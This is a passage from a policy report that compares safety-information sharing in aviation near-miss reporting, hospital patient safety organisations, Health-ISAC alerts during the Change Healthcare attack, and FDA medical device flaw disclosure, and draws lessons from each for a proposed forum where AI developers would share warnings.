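| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports of close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports of close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
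| ASRS | 33 reports of close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Aircraft recorders | 78 automatic instructions to avoid a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | The airlines and ASIAS |
| The FAA's radar system for traffic performance | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

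Some reports may describe the same event, so the rows do not add up to a total.

In the most recent ASRS report, from April 2024, a pilot described much the same problem as in the later crash, though on the approach to a different runway. The pilot had received an automatic alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below, which air traffic control had not mentioned. The pilot asked for better separation between planes on the river approach and helicopters flying up and down the river. ASRS removed the pilot's identity and made the report available to anyone who searched for it, but nobody had to respond.

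### Why the warnings did not lead to action

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that nobody was routinely counting close encounters near the airport before the crash. The FAA used one of its radar systems mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. ASIAS had access to another, but did not actively monitor its data on how close aircraft came to each other. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. Even after the crash, early estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

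The measure that ASIAS did follow had a serious gap at low altitude. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. It does not give those instructions to a descending plane below 900 feet, because at low altitude they would often be false alarms. ASIAS had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the runways, where planes were higher, but it could not detect the same pattern close to the airport. The earlier traffic warnings did work at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them for the airlines' safety programmes.

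The airport looked safer than average by this measure, so a safety analyst using it to rank airports would have examined other airports first. Planes there received 13.9 avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally.

PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and the ASIAS data but did not identify an increased risk of collision with helicopters. It lacked the radar data that would have shown how often planes and helicopters came close. The Army had even less information because it did not participate in ASIAS, rarely looked at outside data and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data for safety. Its safety staff did not know that helicopters often exceeded the altitude limit on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened. Radar records show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights there, about half, exceeded it at least once.

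Helicopter crews often did not know that they had triggered an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which is the best evidence in the investigation that wider sharing would have helped. An Army representative also told investigators that such information would be valuable. The FAA had no established process for sending it.

But a lack of information does not explain the crash. One of the FAA's systems automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls over the same period. The reviewers tended to ask whether anyone had broken a rule, when they should have asked whether the aircraft could have collided.

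Local controllers had already identified the danger. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither, and members recalled that senior managers gave them little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that term for hazards on the ground.

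Some staff were afraid to speak up. A safety specialist who had worked at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising concerns, and would speak to the NTSB only once her retirement was final. Legal protection for a report is of limited use if managers can still mistreat the reporter at work.

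The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the main blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route too close to the approach path, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on crews seeing each other, and found failings by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

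That ranking seems right. The FAA already had enough information to move the route, so more information would probably not have led it to do so. Sharing could have made more difference to the Army and other helicopter operators, who could have changed how they flew without waiting for the FAA.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. It also wanted the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near miss promptly, while the relevant data still exist. These recommendations would partly reverse the approach behind ASIAS, which combines data so that members cannot see who was involved. Combined data can reveal a pattern, but a helicopter operator needs to know when its own aircraft has caused an alarm. An AI forum would have the same problem if one developer discovered a flaw in another's model. The forum could keep names out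 of its general warnings, but it should tell the affected company directly and require a reply by a deadline.

### Patient safety organisations

Hospitals have a different reason to keep quiet, because a family's lawyer may want to use a frank account of why a patient died in court. Congress tried to solve this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals and other providers send reports to patient safety organisations (PSOs) that the federal government certifies and lists. A PSO studies reports from many providers and advises them on how to prevent similar harm.

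The Act creates a legal privilege for "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a PSO and sends to it, as well as the PSO's own analyses. In general, nobody can subpoena this material or use it as evidence in state or federal proceedings. The exceptions are narrow. In a criminal case, for example, a judge may allow disclosure after examining the material in private and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also keeps the material confidential outside court and bars a provider from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith.

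The privilege protects the analysis of an event but not the underlying facts. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The family's lawyer can obtain the patient's medical record, which shows the dose, and can question the nurse. The hospital may also write an analysis for its PSO, explaining that two vials looked alike and the ward was short of staff. The lawyer normally can't obtain that analysis. Unlike the FAA's waiver for pilots, the Act does not excuse anyone from a penalty. The family can still sue, and a licensing board can still act on other evidence.

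Courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers documents that a provider needs for more than one purpose. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court ruled that a state regulator could not obtain medication error reports that Walgreens had sent to its PSO. Two years later, Kentucky's supreme court refused to extend the privilege to information that state rules required a hospital to put in an incident report. It softened its position in 2016, holding that judges should not search a hospital's protected files if the hospital had met its state reporting duties in another way.

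Florida's supreme court went further against the hospitals in 2017. The state's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. Southern Baptist Hospital argued that the federal Act protected incident reports it had placed in its patient safety system. The court disagreed because Florida law already required the hospital to create and keep those reports. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that sending a mandatory record to a PSO will keep it confidential.

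This rule is fair to patients, but it makes it harder for a hospital to decide, soon after an accident, which document serves which purpose. AI developers could face the same difficulty if a law protected what they told each other but required them to report serious incidents to an authority. They would need to keep the mandatory report separate from their more candid analysis for the forum, and to include the facts in both.

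A 2019 review of the programme by the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Most also said that the feedback had helped them prevent further harm. These answers came from hospitals judging their own decision to join, and they do not measure how many patients avoided injury. Some hospitals that did not join thought a PSO would duplicate their other safety work. Uncertainty about the legal protection also discouraged participation.

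The programme has been slower to produce national lessons. Each hospital chooses its own PSO, so reports go to many organisations rather than to a single body like NASA. The government planned to combine the reports, with identities removed, in a national network of databases, but it published the first results only in 2019, 14 years after the Act. One obstacle was that the network needed reports in a standard format, and many hospitals recorded accidents differently.

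## Health-ISAC: alerts for hospitals and their suppliers

Hospitals report computer attacks to Health-ISAC, formerly called NH-ISAC, and medical mistakes to patient safety organisations. Health-ISAC's members include hospitals, insurers, and the makers of drugs and medical devices. It also looks for weak points in its members' systems and warns the owners privately. If one AI developer found a flaw in another's model, an AI forum could likewise warn the model's owner privately.

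### Who belongs and who pays

ProPublica's *Health Isac Inc* lists Health-ISAC as a nonprofit business league, the US tax category for trade associations. Health-ISAC's revenue grew from about $450,000 in 2013 to $13.7 million in 2024, when it spent slightly more than it earned.

Health-ISAC classed 97.5% of its revenue as "contributions" in its 2024 filing, whereas the Aviation ISAC reports almost all of its income as payment for services. The difference is probably a matter of bookkeeping, because Health-ISAC recorded nearly all its income as payment for services in 2015 and nearly all as contributions in 2016. The "contributions" probably include membership fees and sponsorship. Conferences also bring in a lot of money. Siviq, which compiles tax filings, lists $3.08 million in receipts from the centre's summit in what appears to be the 2022 filing, more than a quarter of that year's revenue.

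Members elect the board, and directors generally serve for three years without pay. Health-ISAC (2025) lists the 15 directors of the 2026 board and their employers. Five work for hospitals or hospital groups, five for drug companies, four for makers of devices and other medical technology, and one for the insurer Humana. Suppliers therefore hold nine seats and hospitals five. All five hospital directors are senior security or technology executives, and many small hospitals can't afford to employ one.

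Health-ISAC is closer to its sector's policy body than the Aviation ISAC is. The *Cybersecurity Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026) records that Greg Garcia runs the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which works with government on policy. Health-ISAC's 2024 tax filing lists him among its staff, with pay of $290,720. A hospital that wants to keep its reports away from the sector's dealings with government could reasonably ask how the two organisations separate their work.

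Health-ISAC gained 178 member organisations in 2024 and kept 97% of its existing ones, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Members have headquarters in at least 27 countries, including Belgium, Japan and Brazil. The centre's membership page lists more than 140 countries, but this counts everywhere that members operate, so a single multinational drug company could account for dozens of them.

Hospitals outside the United States may also be able to get help from regional or national groups. The European Health ISAC is separate from Health-ISAC and has its own network for exchanging indicators, though ENISA notes that the European group's members can attend Health-ISAC's European summits. Belgian hospitals cooperate through a nonprofit called SHIELD. Belgium's health ministry, SPF Santé publique (2026), reports that more than 90% of the country's general hospitals are working to comply with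 NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. That figure does not show how many of them belong to Health-ISAC.

### How a targeted alert works

When a software company announces a flaw, an ordinary bulletin goes to every member, and each must check whether it uses the software, while a targeted alert goes only to an organisation that appears to have the flaw.

Suppose a hospital technician opens a patient database to the internet so that a contractor can test it, then forgets to close it. Analysts can find the database by searching the results of internet scans, which record the computers that answer a connection request. The answer often includes the software's name and version, so the analysts can identify it without breaking in.

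The analysts then have to work out who owns the database. Its internet address may be registered to the hospital, or the computer's security certificate may contain the hospital's name. Finding the owner is harder if a cloud company or an outside supplier hosts the database. The analysts then send the hospital's security team the address, a description of the likely problem and advice on fixing it. The team must still check the warning, because a scan may not show whether someone has already applied a fix or protected the system in another way.

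Sending the warning privately keeps attackers from learning about the database while it is still open. It also spares other members from reading about a problem they don't have. According to Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC Finished Intelligence Reports* (2025), the centre will also contact a member directly if it learns of an imminent threat to that member.

Health-ISAC sent 466 targeted alerts in the second quarter of 2025, according to its *Health Sector Heartbeat 2025 Q2* (2025). The most common subjects were exposed databases, exposed remote-access tools and "dangling" DNS records. A DNS record directs a web address to a computer. The record is left dangling if a hospital stops renting the computer but keeps the record. A criminal may then be able to take over the destination and put up a fake page at the hospital's address.

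The first-quarter figure was 220, according to HEAL Security's third-party summary, *Health-ISAC Heartbeat flags surge in ransomware, VPN exploits across healthcare systems*, which brings the total for the first half of the year to 686. The number more than doubled between the two quarters, but a single flaw can produce a burst of alerts and the centre may also have searched more widely, so the rise doesn't mean that hospitals became twice as vulnerable. Later in the year, the centre sent more than 100 alerts about one flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages connections to a network, according to Health-ISAC's *Health ISAC 2025 Quarterly Insights Q3* (2025).

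There appears to be no published figure for how often recipients act on these alerts. Health-ISAC could measure this fairly easily by rescanning the same addresses after a week and publishing the percentage that members had fixed.

The alerts are also a benefit of membership, so a hospital that has not joined may hear nothing about an equally exposed database. That may be acceptable for a subscription service, but an AI forum should warn any developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, whether or not the developer is a member.

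### Members first, the public later

Health-ISAC often releases a warning in stages. After ransomware hit the hospital chain Ascension on 8 May 2024, the centre received indicators the next day and gave them to members under TLP:AMBER, as slides from the Colorado Office of eHealth Innovation show. On 10 May it published an advisory on the ransomware group Black Basta, marked TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR.

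The centre treats less urgent material in the same way. Members received the full report on its 2024 exercises in February 2025, while the public got a brief summary (Health-ISAC, 2025). Staged release gives companies a reason to pay for membership and defenders a head start, but it also means a hospital outside the centre may learn about an attack a day late and in less detail.

The middle layer is less secure than its label suggests. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, republishes Health-ISAC reports marked TLP:GREEN on its website. According to AHA's *H-ISAC* page, GREEN information may go to Health-ISAC members and trusted partners, such as law enforcement and other ISACs. But in November 2026 anyone could open the list of reports without logging in. The text of at least one report, Health-ISAC's *Daily Cyber Headlines* (2025), also appeared in an ordinary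 web search.

Health-ISAC works closely with the AHA and may have agreed to this public posting, but if so it should have changed the label, because GREEN reports may not be shared through public channels. The posting probably does little harm, since the headlines include a data breach that a Canadian phone company had already disclosed, and other reports on the list cover flaws that software makers had announced. The greater danger is that readers get used to seeing GREEN reports in public and become careless with a sensitive one. An AI forum should not rely on a GREEN label to protect the details of a dangerous capability.

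### What happened at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group's Optum unit, passes claims, payments and other information between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* describes it as the main source of more than 100 critical functions in US health care.

UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that criminals entered Change's systems on 12 February 2024 (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). They used compromised login details on a Citrix remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the network and copied data, then launched ransomware on 21 February. UnitedHealth immediately disconnected Change's data centres, which stopped the attack from spreading but cut off services that hospitals and pharmacies needed.

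A targeted alert might not have prevented this. An internet scan can find a remote access portal, but it can't show that criminals have a working password, and it may not show whether the portal requires a second proof of identity.

Health-ISAC told its members about the attack on the day the ransomware struck, its security chief, Errol Weiss, said in TechTarget's *Reflecting on the Change Healthcare cyberattack, one year later*. It sent them incident response resources and advice on which network connections to keep. Over the following days, about 700 people joined its secure chat channels and posted more than 1,600 messages. The centre began obtaining indicators on 23 February.

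The AHA was also advising hospitals, and its advice was more drastic at first. On 22 February, AHA's *UnitedHealth Group's Change Healthcare Experiencing Cyberattack that Could Impact Health Care Providers* (2024) recommended that potentially exposed organisations consider disconnecting from all of Optum until someone independently judged it safe. Change had said it believed the problem was confined to its own systems, but the AHA had no independent confirmation of this.

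Some hospitals cut every connection to UnitedHealth and so lost electronic prescriptions and approvals for planned procedures, which made the disruption worse. Weiss called the disconnections an overreaction in an interview with McGee (2024), in *Groups Warn Health Sector of Change Healthcare Cyber Fallout*. That is a little unfair, since the hospitals' own trade association had recommended that they consider something similar.

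The AHA soon narrowed its advice. Change announced on 23 February that it was highly confident that the other UnitedHealth systems were safe. The next day, the AHA's *UnitedHealth Group’s Change Healthcare’s Continued Cyberattack Impacting Health Care Providers* (2024) recommended disconnecting only from the Change applications that were still unavailable.

Health-ISAC's *Change Healthcare / Optum Network Connectivity and Additional Recommendations* (2024), published on 26 February, five days after the ransomware attack, urged organisations that had cut off Optum to reconsider at once, but to stay disconnected from Change. Weiss told McGee that the centre hoped to clear up the confusion. According to Weiss, Health-ISAC's members had received advice on connections from the first day, so the delay mattered most to hospitals that relied on public guidance. Also on 26 February, AHA's *Change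 Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024) described the centre's recommendations as consistent with AHA's earlier guidance, although AHA's first advisory had contradicted them.

The main thing hospitals lacked was independent evidence that it was safe to reconnect. Health-ISAC based its advice about Optum on a written assurance from UnitedHealth, the company under attack. CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, complained to the US health department that many providers felt they were "operating in the dark". Its members wanted assurances from outside assessors.

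Witty testified that UnitedHealth contacted the FBI within hours and gave it technical indicators and details of how the attackers had operated. He did not mention giving this information to hospitals or Health-ISAC, although that doesn't prove the company withheld it. CHIME's chair told a congressional hearing that fear of liability often discourages hospitals from sharing details of attacks even with each other, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What healthcare learned from the Change hack*.

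An AI forum could face the same problem after a serious incident. The developer involved would know the most and would have strong reasons to reassure everyone. The forum should therefore have outside experts ready to check such assurances, and members should agree in advance to give those experts access.

### The disputed cause

In its public bulletin, Health-ISAC also repeated a theory from RedSense, a security company, that the attackers had got in through two newly announced flaws in ScreenConnect, a tool for controlling computers remotely. The centre added that nobody could yet confirm the details of the attack, and it listed indicators that hospitals could use to check their own ScreenConnect systems.

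ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, disputed the theory. ConnectWise (2024) said it knew of no confirmed connection and had not found Change among its customers. RedSense stood by its claim and told McGee that Change could have been exposed through another company's network.

Witty's later testimony makes the theory very unlikely. He said the criminals used compromised login details to get in through a different product. The dates also fit badly, because the criminals entered on 12 February, a day before a researcher reported the ScreenConnect flaw to ConnectWise and a week before ConnectWise disclosed it publicly. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its maker learns of it, so the dates alone don't rule the theory out. Witty cautioned that the investigation was continuing.

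Health-ISAC's practical advice was still sound. According to Weiss, criminals were widely exploiting the ScreenConnect flaws, so anyone who used the tool needed to update it. But the indicators probably would not have helped a hospital learn whether the group that attacked Change had also entered its network. The centre had tested samples itself during the Petya outbreak, but this time it passed on another company's theory before anyone had established the facts.

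The caveat also got lost as others repeated the warning. *Change Healthcare cyberattack still impacting pharmacies, as H-ISAC issues alert* (Fox, 2024) reported the centre's account of the theory but left out its statement that nobody could confirm the details. The SC Media headline *ConnectWise link to Change Healthcare breach corroborated* went further, although an expert quoted in the article said he could not definitively confirm the link. John Riggi, the AHA's security adviser, urged members to load the indicators into their defences as soon as possible (AHA, 2024).

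The bulletin could have reduced the risk of confusion by separating the well-supported claim that criminals were exploiting ScreenConnect from the speculative claim that they had used it against Change. AI developers will also need to separate what is well supported from what is speculative when they warn each other about a model's behaviour before they understand its cause. If the first explanation proves wrong, the forum should send a correction to everyone who received the original warning.

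The labels were inconsistent too. Health-ISAC printed the indicators in a public document marked WHITE and also placed them in an automated member feed called "AMBER MEMBERS". A member that looked only at the feed's name might have withheld the indicators from a supplier, even though anyone could download them. Automated feeds should carry each item's own label rather than one label for the whole feed.

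### Finding the next Change Healthcare

Hospitals could not have learned from better indicators how much they depended on a single supplier. In April 2024, Weiss recommended in *Health-ISAC's response to the Change Healthcare incident and Recommendations for Action* that the sector identify its most important suppliers and hold exercises to find single points of failure. The Health Sector Coordinating Council set up a group to map the sector's critical functions, according to its *HSCC Cyber Working Group 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The council published a mapping toolkit in 2025.

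According to its annual report, the council had already considered "this exact situation" in its strategic plan. The sector therefore knew about the general danger before the attack, much as the aviation centre did before the attack on Collins Aerospace. A map is more useful than this general knowledge because it can show a particular hospital which services would stop and which replacements to arrange.

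### Small hospitals and the people to act

Exercises let hospitals test whether they could act on a warning. Health-ISAC ran seven in 2025, through regional workshops with members and partners. The main lessons, according to Industrial Cyber's *Health-ISAC flags gaps in cyber resilience and incident response*, were that organisations need to detect threats early, contain them quickly and have clear rules for declaring an incident. They also need a way to communicate if their normal systems fail. The exercises exposed poor coordination between computer security and physical security teams.

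These lessons mostly concern organisations with several teams to coordinate. They do not address small hospitals where one technician looks after every computer. If a targeted alert arrives while that technician is on leave, the exposed database may stay open, however accurate the alert. No published exercise result shows how often this happens.

In 2025 the Health Sector Coordinating Council published a paper on providers with few resources. Witty supported mandatory minimum security standards for health care if hospitals in need, such as rural ones, received funding and training to meet them. In July 2026 the council and Health-ISAC held a national exercise, Operation Vital Signs. It may have tested small hospitals' ability to respond, if enough of them took part.

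Hospitals outside the United States also lack capacity. Three in four Belgian hospitals urgently needed to do more to reach the required level of cybersecurity, according to FOD Volksgezondheid's *Belgische ziekenhuizen versterken cyberbeveiliging via sectorbrede samenwerking* (2026), which drew on assessments of more than 50 hospitals. Belgium organises monthly exercises in handling cyber incidents.

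After sending an urgent alert, a centre could telephone hospitals that have no security staff and put them in touch with a technician who can make the repair. This would cost more than another email, and larger members or the government would probably have to pay for it. An AI forum would need a similar arrangement for small developers that release capable models but have nobody on call to investigate a warning.

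## Medical device flaws: when a regulator rewards sharing

A hospital can close an exposed database itself, but only the manufacturer can rewrite the software in an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. Hospitals therefore depend on manufacturers to admit flaws in their own products, even though doing so can hurt sales and invite lawsuits.

Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has let manufacturers skip one kind of formal report if they fix a dangerous flaw quickly and take an active part in an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). A government that wanted AI developers to join a forum could offer them a similar exemption.

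### From the finder to the hospital

Suppose a security researcher discovers that an insulin pump carries out dose commands from any nearby radio without checking who sent them. If she publishes the method immediately, hospitals can take precautions, but an attacker can use it before there is a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the manufacturer privately and delays publication while it prepares a fix. The manufacturer then works through intake, triage, repair, disclosure and notice to regulators, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure for Medical Devices*.

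During triage, the manufacturer's staff judge how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. A false thermometer reading, for example, is usually less harmful than a wrong dose of insulin.

The FDA sets minimum contents for the notice that customers receive, but it has no detailed rules on what to leave out. A sensible division would look like this:

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do without |
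|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The full method of attack, so that engineers can reproduce it | Nothing |
| ISAO members | The faulty component and how to test for it | Working attack code, in most cases |
| Readers of a government advisory | The affected models, the severity and any workaround | Attack code and the names of hospitals that use the device |
| Hospital | The likely effect on patients, a workaround and later the fix | Attack code |

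Government teams can also start the process. In one of the FDA's examples, a Department of Homeland Security team called ICS-CERT tells a manufacturer that its device has an open communication port.

ISAO participants can ask the government to treat their information, including the manufacturer's secrets and the attack method, as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. If it qualifies, the government withholds it from freedom of information requests, and regulators and civil litigants can't use it.

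A flaw is much harder to keep secret once the notice goes out, because attackers will probably hear about a notice sent to every hospital that uses a pump. They can then compare the old software with the new to find what changed. The manufacturer may also have to warn hospitals before it has a fix, and the notice then needs to include a workaround, such as disconnecting the device from the hospital network.

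### The 2016 bargain

Federal rules known as part 806 require manufacturers to promptly report certain device corrections and removals to the FDA. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which the FDA issued on 28 December 2016, explains when the agency wants such a report for a security flaw.

Whether fixing a flaw requires a part 806 report depends on the risk of physical harm to patients. The risk is "controlled" if it is acceptably low after counting existing safeguards. Fixing a flaw with controlled risk is a routine improvement and generally needs no report. Flaws that only expose patient records usually belong in this category, because the guidance does not count a loss of privacy as patient harm.

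If the safeguards are inadequate, the risk is "uncontrolled" and the manufacturer must report. But the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer meets all four of these conditions:

1. There are no known deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
2. As soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after learning of the flaw, the manufacturer tells its customers and users. It also identifies interim safeguards and develops a plan to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, documenting the reasons for its timetable.
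3. As soon as possible, and no later than 60 days after learning of the flaw, the manufacturer fixes it, validates the change and distributes the fix, so that the remaining risk is acceptable. It follows up with users after that as needed.
4. The manufacturer actively participates in an ISAO that shares flaws and threats affecting medical devices, and gives the ISAO its customer notices when it notifies customers.

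In its notice to customers, the manufacturer should describe the flaw and its likely impact as it understands them, along with any interim safeguards. It should state that it is addressing the risk as fast as it can. It should also either state that a fix is on the way or offer extra layers of defence, and promise news about a fix. Neither the safeguards nor the fix should create more risk than the original flaw. Sometimes a safeguard outside the device can be the long-term solution.

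If the insulin pump's manufacturer learned of the flaw on 1 March, it would have to notify customers by 31 March and distribute a fix by 30 April. If the flaw contributed to a patient's death on 10 April, the manufacturer would lose the relief and have to report the correction under part 806. It would also have to report the death under a separate rule. The FAA's waiver for pilots has a similar limit.

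The relief is weaker than a legal exemption, because the duty to report remains in the regulations and the guidance does not bind the FDA. Manufacturers of the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, must still describe the flaw and the fix in their annual reports, where the FDA recommends that they name any ISAO they told. For devices without an annual report, the agency may have to learn about the flaw from the customer notice or other sources.

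The draft of January 2016 had been stricter, giving manufacturers 30 days both to notify users and to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (National Law Review, *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*, 2016). The longer deadline for a fix seems right, because a hurried change to a device that keeps someone alive could do more harm than the flaw.

### What "active" membership requires

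The ISAO condition worried the industry. Mezher (2016) reported in *Questions Remain on How Device Cybersecurity Data Sharing Will Work* that it was unclear, when the draft appeared, how these organisations would work or who would govern them. Trade groups also raised concerns, according to The Gray Sheet's *Companies Nervous About 'Sharing' Organizations Touted In FDA Cyber Guidance*. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Postmarket Cybersecurity Guidance* reports that critics also complained that the draft required active participation without defining it.

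The FDA kept the condition and added a definition. To decide whether a manufacturer is an active participant, the FDA considers whether:

- The manufacturer belongs to an ISAO that shares flaws and threats affecting medical devices.
- The ISAO has documented policies on participant agreements, business processes, operating procedures and privacy.
- The manufacturer shares information about flaws with the ISAO, including any customer notices about them.
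- The manufacturer has documented processes for assessing and responding to what the ISAO sends it, and can trace that information to its own risk assessments and safeguards.

The agency recommends that manufacturers keep evidence that they meet all four criteria. The last criterion is the most demanding, because a company that joins but ignores the warnings would fail it. But the guidance sets no minimum number of contributions, and it does not require the FDA to approve an ISAO. A manufacturer that finds no flaws, perhaps because it doesn't search thoroughly, could contribute nothing for years and still qualify.

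### Health-ISAC and MedISAO

The guidance gives Health-ISAC as an example of a suitable ISAO. The FDA had signed a memorandum with the centre and a device security consortium (*MOU 225-16-024*), and a newer agreement (*MOU 225-24-002*) continues the cooperation on threats to devices. Health-ISAC's members include both hospitals and device makers, so a manufacturer's warning can reach the people who use a pump as well as the companies that make similar ones.

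Promenade Software launched MedISAO for a narrower group, the people and companies that design, make or support medical devices (Today's Medical Developments). MedISAO (2018) announced a memorandum with the FDA and Health-ISAC that October, and said that membership met a key part of the FDA's guidance. A third body, Sensato-ISAO, also signed a memorandum with the FDA (FDA, *MOU 225-18-030*).

Medcrypt, which sells security products to device makers, bought MedISAO in autumn 2020. Medcrypt has used the purchase to offer ISAO membership to small and medium-sized companies, according to its *U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Extends its Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*.

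The current agreement, FDA's *MOU 225-24-009*, dates from April 2024 and runs for five years, but either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It creates no binding obligations. The FDA will not use it to give MedISAO trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and MedISAO's sharing must respect its agreements with members. The two sides also hope essential warnings will reach non-members, which would address a weakness in Health-ISAC's targeted alerts.

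Most of this was still a plan in 2024. Almost six years after the first memorandum, MedISAO "intends to work with its members to establish a mechanism" for sharing risks with the wider health sector and the FDA. Members may have been exchanging plenty of information among themselves, but the text is not good evidence that warnings were reaching hospitals.

A Medcrypt vice president, Seth Carmody, signed the agreement for MedISAO. Medcrypt therefore runs a body that receives reports of flaws in manufacturers' devices, while also selling those manufacturers products to prevent such flaws. Its expertise could improve the ISAO's advice, but a manufacturer might reasonably fear that a candid report will lead to a sales call. AI developers would have the same worry if a seller of AI security tools ran their forum.

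### What the 2022 law changed

In December 2022, Congress made much of the bargain mandatory for new devices by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance to Address New Federal Requirements*.

It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly enough to include a device whose only connection is a USB port. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that applies to market a cyber device must:

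- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address flaws in a reasonable time after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide regular updates for known unacceptable flaws;
- provide a fix as soon as possible for any critical flaw that could cause uncontrolled risk; and
- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device.

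The section does not mention ISAOs. Before 2023, a manufacturer could treat fast repairs and coordinated disclosure as conditions for avoiding a part 806 report. The law now requires both for a new cyber device, whether or not the manufacturer joins an ISAO. But it sets no deadline in days, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid the report must still meet the 30-day and 60-day limits. The new duties do not apply to a pump already on the market until its manufacturer submits a new application, for example to modify the pump, though the FDA keeps its general safety powers over older devices.

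The software list could serve some of the same purposes as an ISAO. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used third-party components, which raised safety concerns across many kinds of device. A hospital with a list for each of its devices can search for a faulty component on the day the flaw becomes public, without waiting to hear from each manufacturer. The law requires manufacturers to give the list only to the FDA, but FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that users get it too, in machine-readable form.

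The incentive still stands in 2026. The FDA's new guidance, issued on 3 February, supplements the 2016 document and uses its idea of uncontrolled risk to interpret section 524B. In July the agency's website still listed the 2016 document as final. The FDA has added a cover note to it about new quality rules but left the four conditions in place. An update seems overdue, as Medcrypt's *Cybersecurity in FDA CDRH's Proposed Guidance List for Fiscal Year 2025* argued when the agency left one out of its plans for that year.

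### St. Jude Medical in 2016

A dispute in 2016 shows how much the incentive depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. The FDA published its draft guidance on 22 January and the final version on 28 December. Between those dates, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falls in share prices, claimed in a report that some of St. Jude Medical's heart devices lacked even basic protection and that hackers could make them malfunction, putting patients at severe risk. St. Jude denied the allegations, according to NetSec.news' *Final Cybersecurity Guidance on Medical Devices Issued by FDA* (2016).

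Hospitals and patients thus heard about an alleged danger from an investor who stood to profit from alarming them. The FDA's bargain would have done little to prevent this, because it reduces paperwork for manufacturers but offers nothing to someone who finds a flaw and can make money by publicising it.

The final guidance would not have settled the disagreement either. The 30-day and 60-day deadlines apply only if a risk is uncontrolled, and the manufacturer makes that judgement first. The FDA recommends that manufacturers use a documented process and consider a standard scoring system. It can take enforcement action later if a manufacturer leaves a dangerous flaw in place. But a company that believes a flaw is harmless, whether sincerely or because the belief is convenient, will see no need for either a part 806 report or the ISAO route.

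AI developers would face this problem whenever an outsider claimed that a model's safeguards had failed and the developer disagreed. A rule that rewards sharing needs someone other than the developer to test the claim.

### Sharing or membership fees?

Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show what membership adds. In one, a manufacturer learns that attackers could load unauthorised software onto its device through an open port. It warns customers and its ISAO within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60. If it is an active member, the FDA does not expect a part 806 report. In the other, a researcher finds that an unauthorised person could reprogram an implanted device, such as a defibrillator, because of a password built into it. The manufacturer distributes a fix within 60 days but reports to the FDA because it does not actively participate in an ISAO.

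Patients using either manufacturer's device get a fix within 60 days. The main difference is that one manufacturer reports to the ISAO and the other to the FDA.

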